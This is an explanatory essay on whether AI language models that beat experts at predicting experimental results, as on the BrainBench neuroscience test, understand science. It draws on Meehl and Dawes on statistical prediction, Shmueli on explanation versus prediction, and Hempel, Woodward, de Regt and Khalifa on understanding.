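# Does accurate prediction of experimental results amount to understanding a scientific domain?

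## What can AI systems predict about experiments, and what is in dispute?

Outcome prediction means forecasting the result of an experiment from its background and methods. Scientists do it informally whenever they choose which study to run. In 2024 a team based at University College London reported that language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, predicted results better than specialists on a neuroscience test. Other groups have since set similar tests in chemistry, materials science, medicine and machine learning.

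The dispute is mostly about why these systems predict accurately. They might have some grasp of how brains or molecules behave. They might also be using statistical patterns in published results, or details in a study's description that reveal its result.

Whether any of this counts as understanding depends on the definition. A workable definition is knowing what a result depends on well enough to say what would happen if conditions changed. A student who has only memorised that a drug lowers blood pressure does not yet meet this definition, but has at least begun to once they can also say what the drug would do in a patient who lacks its target.

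### What a language model does

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", where "all" is a likely next word and "of" is an unlikely one. Developers train a large model by having it predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the predictions.

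A language model can pick up facts by learning to predict the next word, without anyone entering them. Jurafsky and Martin give examples. A sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in "flowers" teaches the model something about flowers, and "the square root of 4 is 2" teaches it a little arithmetic. If "he" often follows "the professor said that", the model may come to associate professors with men. Training treats these cases the same way, because a fact about the world and a habit of writers both help predict the next word. Much of the argument about predicting experiments is over which of the two a model relies on.

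A language model assigns each token in a passage a probability given all the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole passage, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on simple language models. A researcher can therefore measure the probability a model assigns to a passage that someone else wrote.

### The BrainBench test

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They call most scientific tests of language models backward-looking because a good answer only requires recalling an accepted fact, such as the year of the Gettysburg Address. BrainBench is meant to be forward-looking, more like predicting who will win the next set of a table tennis match.

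The test has 200 items, each based on a 2023 abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result. They left the background and methods alone and changed as little as they could, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". If one edit required others, they made those too. Luo and colleagues wanted the altered abstract to be "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent", and they told the neuroscientists to leave no wording elsewhere that would reveal the change.

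Human experts saw both versions, chose the one they took to be genuine, and rated their confidence and their expertise on that item. The researchers did not put the question to the models in words at all. They fed in each version separately and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a passage is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right\}$$

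Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the passage $X$, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, $t$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. In words: take the logarithm of each token's probability, average, change the sign, and exponentiate. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it faced seven equally likely tokens at every step. The decision rule is to take the less surprising version:

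$$X_{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}}) < \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}}) \\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer counts as correct when the original has the lower perplexity. The size of the gap serves as the model's confidence.

In an invented test item, mice learn that a tone comes before a mild shock. As the mice learn this, experimenters use a drug to silence a group of cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The original abstract reports that the mice froze less at the tone the next day, and concludes that the cells help to form the memory. The altered abstract reports that they froze more, and concludes that the cells hinder its formation.

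Suppose that each version has 250 tokens and that the log-probabilities of the original add up to −500. The average is −2, so the perplexity is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$. Tokens before the first edit have the same probabilities in the altered version. At the edit, the model assigns "more" a probability of 0.10, where it assigned "less" 0.30, which lowers the total by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The rewritten conclusion lowers the total by another 3.9. The new total is −505, the average is −2.02, and the perplexity is $e^{2.02} \approx 7.54$. The original's perplexity is lower by 0.15, so the model is marked correct.

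A gap that small is realistic. For Mistral-7B, one of the models in the study, Luo and colleagues show perplexities mostly between about 5 and 15. In the three items they trace word by word in their supplement, the gaps run from a few hundredths to roughly half a point. Averaging over a long passage shrinks the difference. In the invented item, the total log-probabilities differ by 5, so the model gives the original passage about 150 times the probability of the altered one.

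In results published in November 2024, fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average. Counting only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised the human figure to 66.2%. The models came from four families released in 2022 and 2023 (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) and were far weaker than today's systems. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as models many times larger.

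The comparison is limited because the human score of 63.4% reflects what neuroscientists can do from memory, often outside their specialty. The experts had about ten years' experience on average, but they ranged from students to faculty. Each answered a handful of items from across the field, in an online study that excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up. Specialists with time to consult the literature might do much better.

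Recall of abstracts seen in training is a poor explanation of the models' result. Luo and colleagues looked for statistical signs of memorisation and found none. They also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which could not have included the test items, and the largest of these models still reached 72%.

Results from harder tests in 2026 are more mixed. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that models were between 14% and 26% accurate, compared with about 20% for experts. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best AI agent's rankings of laboratory outcomes correlated only moderately with the measured order (0.478, where 1 is perfect).

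### Three explanations of the accuracy

**Literature patterns** are statistical regularities across many papers that link topics and methods to results. If most studies that silence amygdala cells report less fear, the next such study probably will too, and a model can predict this without representing anything about how fear memories form. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience works in a similar way, drawing more on many noisy signals from across its subfields than on step-by-step deduction. Bradley Love, the senior author, drew a broader conclusion about science, saying in Lab News' *LLMs’ neuroscience predictions leave the experts trailing* that a great deal of research "conforms to existing patterns of results in the literature".

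**Framing cues** are features of how a study is selected, worded or presented that reveal its result without giving information about the phenomenon. Journals prefer positive findings, so "the treatment worked" is a decent guess for any published trial. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), a position paper, hypothesizes that models inherit this bias and proposes testing this by giving models the starting information of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and checking whether they overrate the ones that failed. Wording can also reveal the result. Authors write the background section of an abstract after they know the result, and they tend to introduce ideas that the result supports. The BrainBench editors removed wording that openly contradicted the altered result, but a slant in the opening sentences is much harder to find and remove.

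A **causal model** represents which variables affect which, and can be used to derive the effects of interventions. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing the value it happens to take. In a simple causal model of the mice's behavior, signals for tone and shock meet in these cells and strengthen a connection, which later produces freezing. Silencing the cells during the lesson prevents the strengthening, so the mice freeze less.

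All three predict "less" for the original item, so a score on such items cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when someone changes the test.

| Explanation | Remove the background and methods | Reword the study but keep the facts | Change the mechanism so that the true result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature patterns | Accuracy falls, because topic and method link the study to earlier results | Little change while topic and method stay recognisable | The prediction stays with the usual result and is now wrong |
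| Framing cues | Accuracy holds if the telltale wording is elsewhere | Accuracy falls, and planted cues pull the choice towards the wrong answer | The prediction stays put as long as the wording does |
| Causal model | Accuracy falls once the facts that fix the result are missing | No change | The prediction moves with the mechanism |

Removing part of the input is the easiest of these tests to run and the least decisive. Luo and colleagues found that their models did much worse when given only the altered sentences. One would expect this drop whether the predictions relied on patterns in the literature, causal models, or cues in the background section.

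Changing the wording is a better way to find out which cues a system relies on. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picks the better of two AI research ideas. The paper tests whether the system relies on prestige by adding the names of famous laboratories to the summaries of the losing ideas. A system that relied on prestige should have become notably less accurate, but this one did not. The result rules out only that cue, and a tester has to think of each of the others separately.

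Changing the mechanism tests understanding, as defined above, most directly. Suppose the mice in the invented item lack the receptor through which the silencing drug acts. The drug would then do nothing, and the mice should freeze as much as untreated ones. The description differs by only a clause and still resembles other amygdala studies, so a predictor that relies on the usual association would still answer "less". But neuroscientists often run this kind of control, so the literature contains a pattern for it too. A convincing test needs a change with no close precedent in the training data, which is hard to establish when that data contains trillions of tokens.

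The explanations can also be true together. A model might rely on a cue for one item and something like a mechanism for the next, or on several sources for the same item. Patterns in the literature exist largely because mechanisms produce them, so a model that absorbs enough patterns may learn parts of the causal structure. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, found that small models trained on neuroscience text spelled backwards did as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and still found similar performance. This counts against the idea that the models need to read as people do, but it does little to show which explanations are right, because reversing the letters preserves the patterns, the cues and the causal information.

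If a predictor has the right answer to a share $k$ of two-choice items and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. By this rough calculation, an accuracy of 81.4% corresponds to $k \approx 0.63$, and the experts' 63.4% to $k \approx 0.27$. The average score doesn't show how much of that 63% each of the three explanations accounts for.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute concerns how much weight to give prediction as well as whether AI systems understand. Tu and colleagues call reliable prediction "a central test of our understanding" of the processes behind an experiment. Luo and colleagues are more reserved. They expect people to keep providing the scientific explanations, and they conclude that prediction is "very important, but not everything". Under the working definition, whether a system understands depends on what it predicts when conditions change,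 so a high score on ordinary test items is at best indirect evidence of understanding.

Whether a system understands a domain is a separate question from whether its users come to understand it. A neuroscientist who learns that one abstract has a perplexity of 7.39 and the other 7.54 gets a hint about the result but no explanation of it. This would be true even if the model contained a perfect causal account of fear memory, because the neuroscientist sees only the scores. Conversely, a predictor that understands nothing could still help its users understand, for example by showing them which findings are surprising given the existing literature.

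A third question is whether the predictions are useful, which can be answered while the other two stay open. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, argues that a researcher who can predict a result accurately need not run the experiment, and can spend the computing budget on experiments whose outcome is uncertain. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested five models on eight small machine-learning tasks and concluded that the predictions can already help researchers decide which experiments to run first but cannot yet replace running them. The models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt than at identifying the changes with large effects.

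Usefulness also depends on calibration, or how closely a predictor's confidence matches its accuracy. On BrainBench, larger perplexity gaps went with more correct answers, so a user could tell which predictions to trust more. On SciPredict, accuracy stayed near 20% however confident the models were. Models are also more useful if they and people make different mistakes. On BrainBench, the items that were hard for models correlated only weakly with those that were hard for experts (0.15). Luo and colleagues cite work, later published as *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, in which combining the two sets of judgements outperformed either alone.

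None of that requires the model to understand neuroscience, but whether it does still matters to users. Luo and colleagues mention the risk that scientists will drop a study because a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. If the model's accuracy comes mainly from patterns in the literature, it will tend to be wrong about results that contradict the literature, and dropping those studies would harm the field most.

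## If a system predicts better than experts, must it understand more than they do?

Psychologists have faced a simpler version of this question. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do or which illness they have. In clinical prediction, a professional forms a judgement from the information. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule or formula combines the information, for example by adding up test scores. Nobody thinks such a formula understands people. So if the formula predicts better than the professional, a system can predict better than an expert without understanding more than the expert does.

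### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl found roughly 20 studies that compared the formulas with clinicians, and in all of them the formula did at least as well. Researchers had expected experienced clinicians to beat the formulas easily.

Later studies mostly agreed. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and reached the same conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons by Grove and colleagues (2000), clinicians clearly did better in about 6%, and the rest split almost evenly between clear wins for the formula and near ties. Meehl himself put the clinicians' share at "not more than 5 percent", in a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

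The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) gives a typical example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An admissions committee in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated applicants to the graduate programme. Some years later, faculty members rated how well 111 of the admitted students had turned out. Dawes predicted the faculty ratings with a formula that used only students' entrance exam scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The formula's predictions correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19, but that figure is based on only 23 students because the committee had changed its rating scale.

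Both correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that the formula accounts for about 14% of the variation and the committee for about 4%. One dean said "twice nothing is nothing" in dismissing a similar comparison.

### Why the formulas win

People are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) points out in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a clinician "has his days" and judges the same case differently on different occasions because of boredom, tiredness and distraction. This random error can only make the judgements less accurate.

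Goldberg tested how much it matters using the records of 861 psychiatric patients, each of whom had taken a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. From the scores alone, 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, and Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the diagnoses, so each formula was purely an imitation of one psychologist.

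In 86% of cases, the imitation was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical imitation. Most imitations were still more accurate than the psychologists when Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

The mathematics shows where the improvement comes from. The accuracy of a judge and of the judge's imitation are

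$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{imitation}} = G R_e .$$

Here $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum of the scores that best predicts them (0.46 in this study), and $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts those (0.77). $G$ is the correlation between the two sums (0.68). $C$ is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses that the first sum misses and the part of the ratings that the second sum misses (0.08).

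A positive $C$ means that the psychologists had noticed something real about how the scores work in combination, which no weighted sum can express. The imitation leaves this out, which lowers its accuracy by $0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64 \approx 0.05$. It also leaves out the judge's inconsistency, which raises its accuracy by $0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.23 \approx 0.07$. The gain is larger than the loss, so the imitation predicts better than the psychologist, even though everything in it came from the psychologist and it lacks some of what the psychologist knew.

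Averaging also removes random error. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical formula imitating a single psychologist. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve the correlation further.

On BrainBench, a model with fixed parameters assigns the same perplexity to the same passage every time, while the neuroscientists answered individually and their performance varied from day to day. Suppose that nine neuroscientists each had a 63.4% chance, the human average, of getting any item right, independently of one another. A majority vote among them would be right about 80% of the time, close to the models' 81.4%. Real neuroscientists share misconceptions, so voting would help less, perhaps much less. But it can still raise a panel's score considerably without any member learning more neuroscience.

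People also weigh information badly. Dawes asks the reader to compare two applicants, one with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that a strength in one measure should make up for a weakness in the other, but few know how many exam points should offset a 0.4 difference in grade average.

The formula's exact weights hardly matter, so it can beat the experts without containing the right answer to that question. When Dawes put the three Oregon measures on a common scale and added them, the correlation with faculty ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.48. Dawes calls this an improper linear model, meaning a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. Even weights of random size averaged a correlation of 0.39 on the same task, as long as each measure counted in the right direction.

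The size of the weights matters so little because two weighted sums of the same measures tend to correlate. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have the same spread, then $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate 0.80. Weights fitted to a small sample can even predict worse than equal weights, because the estimates are unreliable. Dawes recommends at least 15 or 20 observations for each measure before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

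Dawes and a colleague wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". People are good at choosing the variables but bad at combining them. In one study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. The formula could not have worked without the doctors, who knew which features to record.

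A formula can predict successfully and still be very shallow. Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 27 people at Oregon who kept records, the result correlated 0.40 with how happy they rated themselves. The formula would not help anyone work out why a marriage was failing.

### A false model can predict better than a true one

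Adding up three measures with equal weights is almost certainly wrong as an account of what makes a good graduate student. The statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a general reason why a wrong account can still predict better than a right one. Shmueli distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses them to forecast new observations. They call for different choices because a prediction can go wrong in several ways. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(x)$ of an outcome $Y$ is

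$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)).$$

Prediction error has three parts. Noise is the error that would remain even if someone knew the true model exactly. Bias is the error from using a model of the wrong form. Estimation error comes from having to estimate the model's parameters from a limited sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to remove bias, but one who wants accurate predictions should accept some bias if doing so reduces estimation error by more.

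Suppose that how much mice freeze depends strongly on the strength of a shock, $x_1$, and weakly on the temperature of the cage, $x_2$:

$$y = a x_1 + b x_2 + \varepsilon .$$

Let the two causes be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let the noise $\varepsilon$ have variance $s^2$. A researcher has data on $n$ mice and can either include temperature in the model or leave it out. Leaving it out adds a squared bias of $b^2$ on average, because temperature really does matter. It also removes an estimation variance of about $s^2/n$, because there is one less number to estimate. So by the condition in Shmueli's appendix, the model without temperature predicts better whenever

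$$b^2 < \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 0.15$, $s^2 = 1$ and $n = 20$, leaving temperature out adds 0.0225 to the expected squared error through bias and removes 0.05 by reducing variance, so the model that omits a real cause predicts better.

With data from 20 mice, the researcher who includes temperature will estimate its effect so poorly that the estimate will have the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. But this researcher knows that heating the cage would change how much the mice freeze, while the simpler model wrongly implies that it would do nothing. By the working definition of understanding, this researcher therefore understands more, despite predicting less accurately.

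More data reverses the result. With these numbers, including temperature improves predictions from about 45 mice upwards, and with 1,000 mice it removes 0.0225 of error while adding only 0.001. The example may still apply to language models, even though they learn from trillions of tokens, because there may be only a handful of papers on any particular group of cells. A specialist who reasons from a detailed theory based on those few papers could easily do worse than a system that predicts whatever broadly similar studies have found, even if the theory is correct.

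Even plenty of data does not always favour the true model. Dawes describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate the "value" of ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters calculated the value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products, so the importance of each feature depended on the other two. With feedback after every trial, people's estimates came to correlate 0.84 with the true values. Adding the three features gave a correlation of 0.97. The sum is wrong about how the features combine, but it still tracks the value closely because the value goes up with each feature.

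Shmueli's extreme example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe and remained useful for navigation at sea long after astronomers had rejected it. Shmueli treats prediction and explanation as separate qualities rather than opposites, and most models have some of each.

### When the ignored detail matters

Formulas also have the advantage of giving memorable cases no extra weight. Dawes notes that people remember the striking exception, such as the student with a modest test score who went on to earn an advanced degree, and give it more weight than statistics on hundreds of ordinary students.

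Sometimes the vivid detail is the one that matters. Meehl imagined a formula that accurately predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. If the professor breaks a leg, anyone who knows how people get to cinemas will ignore the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs.

The broken-leg example shows what understanding adds, but it supports clinicians' judgment less than one might hope. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and make more correct predictions wrong than wrong ones correct. Real exceptions also barely affect average accuracy. If one case in a hundred is an exception, a formula that gets every one of them wrong loses only one percentage point.

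*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a more worrying failure in a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models, neural networks, scored 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

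The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home asthmatic patients whose risk was low only because they would normally go to intensive care.

The project team reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and might have learned others like it that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression because, although it also associated asthma with lower risk, they could find the number responsible and change it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 patients, and asthma again appeared to be protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons.

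Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake. Those asthmatics also went to intensive care, so predicting a low risk for them was correct, and a model that missed the pattern would have scored worse. The error appears only when someone uses the model to predict what would happen under different treatment. Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. However well the model predicted deaths, it lacked something about asthma that the doctors who sent asthmatics to intensive care evidently knew.

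### How far the comparison extends to language models

These cases show that a system can predict better than experts without understanding more than they do, but they don't show that language models lack understanding. We can tell that Dawes's formula understands nothing because we can read all of it and see that it only adds three numbers together, but nobody can read a model with 7 billion parameters that way.

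Language models also need less guidance from experts than formulas did. Dawes gave people much of the credit for the success of formulas, because experts chose the variables and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. The models tested on BrainBench learned in training which details of an experiment to use. If knowing what to look for is the special skill of experts, as Dawes thought, the models have acquired at least some substitute for it. This seems to be the best reason to think that they have more in common with experts than the old formulas did. But scientists had already done much of the selecting, since papers mostly report variables that researchers thought worth measuring, and every BrainBench item describes an experiment that researchers chose to run.

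Language models also handle a wider range of tasks than formulas do. A formula for predicting the success of graduate students is useless for predicting bankruptcies, whereas one language model can make predictions in neuroscience, chemistry and medicine. This range alone doesn't show understanding, because some crude strategies also work in most fields, such as predicting that a study will find what similar studies found or that the treatment will have an effect. Mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of broad success require a causal model, but their proofs concern success when the system under study changes, not success across many topics.

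Some of the models' advantage may also come from having more information. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, formulas and clinicians worked from the same facts about each case. On BrainBench, the models and the neuroscientists saw the same abstracts, but the models' training data contained far more papers than a neuroscientist could read in a lifetime. Training on so many papers can contribute to understanding, though it can also just give a model more precedents to draw on.

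The broken-leg case does not apply well to language models. Unlike a formula, a language model can take an unexpected fact as input, and its training data includes many accounts of people staying home with broken legs. The equivalent problem for a language model would be an exception with few precedents in the literature.

The asthma case may apply better to predicting experiments, because published experiments reflect researchers' choices much as hospital records reflect doctors' choices. For example, researchers tend to test a drug at doses they expect to work, so a model trained on their papers could learn that the drug reduces freezing without learning that this effect depends on the dose. The model would then predict other published experiments well but mislead a scientist who wanted to try a dose that nobody would normally choose.

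### What beating experts shows

Beating experts means more when the experts are good. An admissions committee whose ratings correlate 0.19 with later success is not hard to beat, and the experts tested on BrainBench and SciPredict did not score high either. A model could beat experts like these and still be wrong about most of the domain.

Dawes often heard the complaint that the studies had used bad judges, and he had a good reply, which was that critics had had 25 years to produce better ones and had not done so. He also saw no reason to assume that good prediction was possible, since luck plays a large part in people's careers. That point applies to experiments too, because some results are nearly unpredictable from the background and methods. His reply about judges is weaker for BrainBench, because specialists who could consult the literature and each other would be obvious candidates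 for better judges.

Even beating those judges would not settle whether a system understands the field. Dawes accepts that understanding differs from prediction, but adds that few people would deny that understanding something brings some ability to predict it. That seems right for most of experimental science, although Shmueli mentions the theory of evolution as a great advance that nobody can test for predictive accuracy in the usual way. If Dawes is right, a system that predicted no better than chance would probably not understand the field. That objection doesn't apply to a system that beats experts, but it didn't apply to Goldberg's imitations of psychologists either.

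If a system beats the experts, the results were more predictable than the experts' scores suggested. Shmueli thinks knowing how predictable results are is useful to science because it gives researchers a benchmark for their theories. If the best predictor does much better than the best explanation, there is probably something left to discover. On BrainBench, that could be a fact about the brain that neuroscientists have overlooked or a fact about how they write abstracts.

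## What would understanding require beyond correct predictions?

Dawes's formula predicted how well graduate students would do just by adding three numbers together. We need an account of understanding to say what the formula lacked. Philosophers of science mostly approached understanding through explanation, because they thought that people understand an event when they can explain why it happened.

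### Hempel's thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that explanations and predictions have the same logical structure. In the simplest case, both are deductions:

$$C_1, \ldots, C_k,\; L_1, \ldots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The $C$s are particular facts, the $L$s are general laws, $E$ describes the event, and the symbol $\vdash$ means that $E$ follows from the facts and laws. The argument explains the event if it has already happened, by showing that it was to be expected, and is a prediction if someone works through it beforehand.

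Hempel takes an example from Galileo. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, and Galileo derived this from the laws of motion. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, a ball fired at speed $v$ and elevation $\theta$ travels a distance

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance is greatest at 45 degrees. The formula also implies that shots at 40 and 50 degrees land equally far away, because $\sin 80° = \sin 100°$, and Galileo remarked with some pride that perhaps nobody had ever observed this. The gunners could predict as well as Galileo at 45 degrees, but his derivation also covered cases that they had never compared.

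The thesis combines two claims. Hempel defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts in time. He left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The usual counterexample to the second claim is the barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm. Hempel discusses a similar case from medicine, Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but we would not say that the spots explain it. Hempel didn't think this settled the matter, because injecting a little virus into the cheek might produce the spots alone. In that case, no strict law connects the spots to the fever, and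 the argument from spots to fever never had the right form.

That reply doesn't work for the flagpole, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives as a standard objection. A pole of height $h$ with the sun at angle $\alpha$ above the horizon casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\alpha$, so a 10-metre pole casts a 17.3-metre shadow when the sun is at 30 degrees. The same laws of optics can be used to derive the height from the shadow. Both derivations meet Hempel's conditions, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Salmon also gave the example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth-control pills and never becomes pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the prediction is perfectly reliable,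 but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

These cases are fairly good analogies for how an AI system might predict experiments without understanding them. A framing cue is like the shadow, because the result shaped the authors' wording and a predictor can infer the result from it. A literature pattern is more like the barometer. Earlier findings predict the new one because the same biology produced both, but they don't cause it.

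### Explaining without predicting

Other philosophers attacked the claim that Hempel did defend. Stephen Toulmin pointed out that Darwin's theory explains how species originate, but no scientist has ever used it to predict a new one. Michael Scriven argued similarly. Hempel replied that people confuse the history of life, which only describes what happened, with the theory of mutation and natural selection, which explains less of that history than they suppose. Explaining why the dinosaurs died out, for example, requires many further hypotheses about their environment and competitors. Hypotheses specific enough to explain the extinction would also have been enough to predict that it was at least probable.

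Scriven's sharper example was paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes. A doctor can therefore explain a case of paresis by pointing to earlier syphilis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so the doctor should predict that any given syphilis patient will not. Hempel replied that buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a lottery, even though only people who buy tickets can win. This seems too harsh, since the doctor has surely explained something. The explanation is incomplete, though, and whatever would complete it would also improve the prediction.

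Hempel conceded that some explanations depend on hindsight. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer but leaves most unharmed. If the only sign that a patient was sensitive to the light is the cancer itself, a doctor can explain the cancer well afterwards but could not have predicted it. Neuroscientists may often be in this position. Their BrainBench scores measure only how well they predict results. They might explain many of the same results well after seeing them, because they could infer from the result which of several possible mechanisms had been at work.

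In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Toulmin used history to separate prediction from understanding. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses by arithmetic from long records, without a theory of what the moon was or why it moved. The Ionian Greeks had theories but could forecast very little. Anaximander thought that the moon was an opening in a ring of fire, and that it went dark when the opening closed. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians could forecast very well but lacked understanding. Whether the Ionians had any understanding is less clear, since their theories were mostly false, but they were at least asking what eclipses depend on.

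### Four accounts of understanding

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops the lesson of the barometer and the flagpole into a theory of explanation. On this view, an explanation must allow people to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on a given factor. Someone who knows only that falling barometer readings precede storms will wrongly expect a storm after pushing the needle down. The equation $s = h/\tan\alpha$ correctly predicts how sawing two metres off the pole would change the shadow. Solved for $h$, it wrongly implies that blocking part of the shadow with a board would shorten the pole. A relation can also hold for some interventions and fail for others, so on this account understanding comes in degrees.

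Such questions are easy to write for the invented experiment on fear in mice. What if the experimenters gave the drug so early that it wore off before the lesson? What if they silenced only half of the cells? A BrainBench item covers only the arrangement the experimenters chose, so a correct answer is little evidence that whoever gave it could predict the results of similar arrangements. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes using what-if questions as the test of whether someone understands a device, following an earlier benchmark that used them for scientific understanding.

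Henk de Regt emphasizes skill in using a theory. By his definition, which Dellsén quotes in *Beyond Explanation*, people understand a phenomenon scientifically when they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. De Regt does not require the theory to be true. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes his idea, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its qualitative consequences without exact calculations. A physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. *Technological Understanding* (2025) notes that intelligibility depends on the scientists as well as the theory, since one community may easily use a theory that another finds difficult.

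Comparing two perplexities does badly by this standard, because it consists of billions of exact calculations and involves no theory that anyone can point to. A chatbot that answers the question about the gas in words seems to do better. But de Regt had people in mind. People are slow at exact calculation, so when they reach the right answer without it, they must grasp the theory in some other way. A language model produces every answer through exact arithmetic, even those that look like intuition. The nearest equivalent test is probably whether a model can predict which way a result will move when it cannot run a simulation.

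Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers have made understanding too mysterious. In his view, understanding why something happened means knowing a correct explanation of it. Understanding improves as people know more of the explanation and know it the way scientists do, by comparing it with plausible alternatives. Suppose a drug makes mice freeze less the day after they are trained with a shock. They may not remember the shock, or the drug may have dulled the pain during training or left them restless the next day. A system that predicts less freezing is right in all three cases, but by Khalifa's standard it hasn't begun to understand the result until it can identify the correct explanation and justify it.

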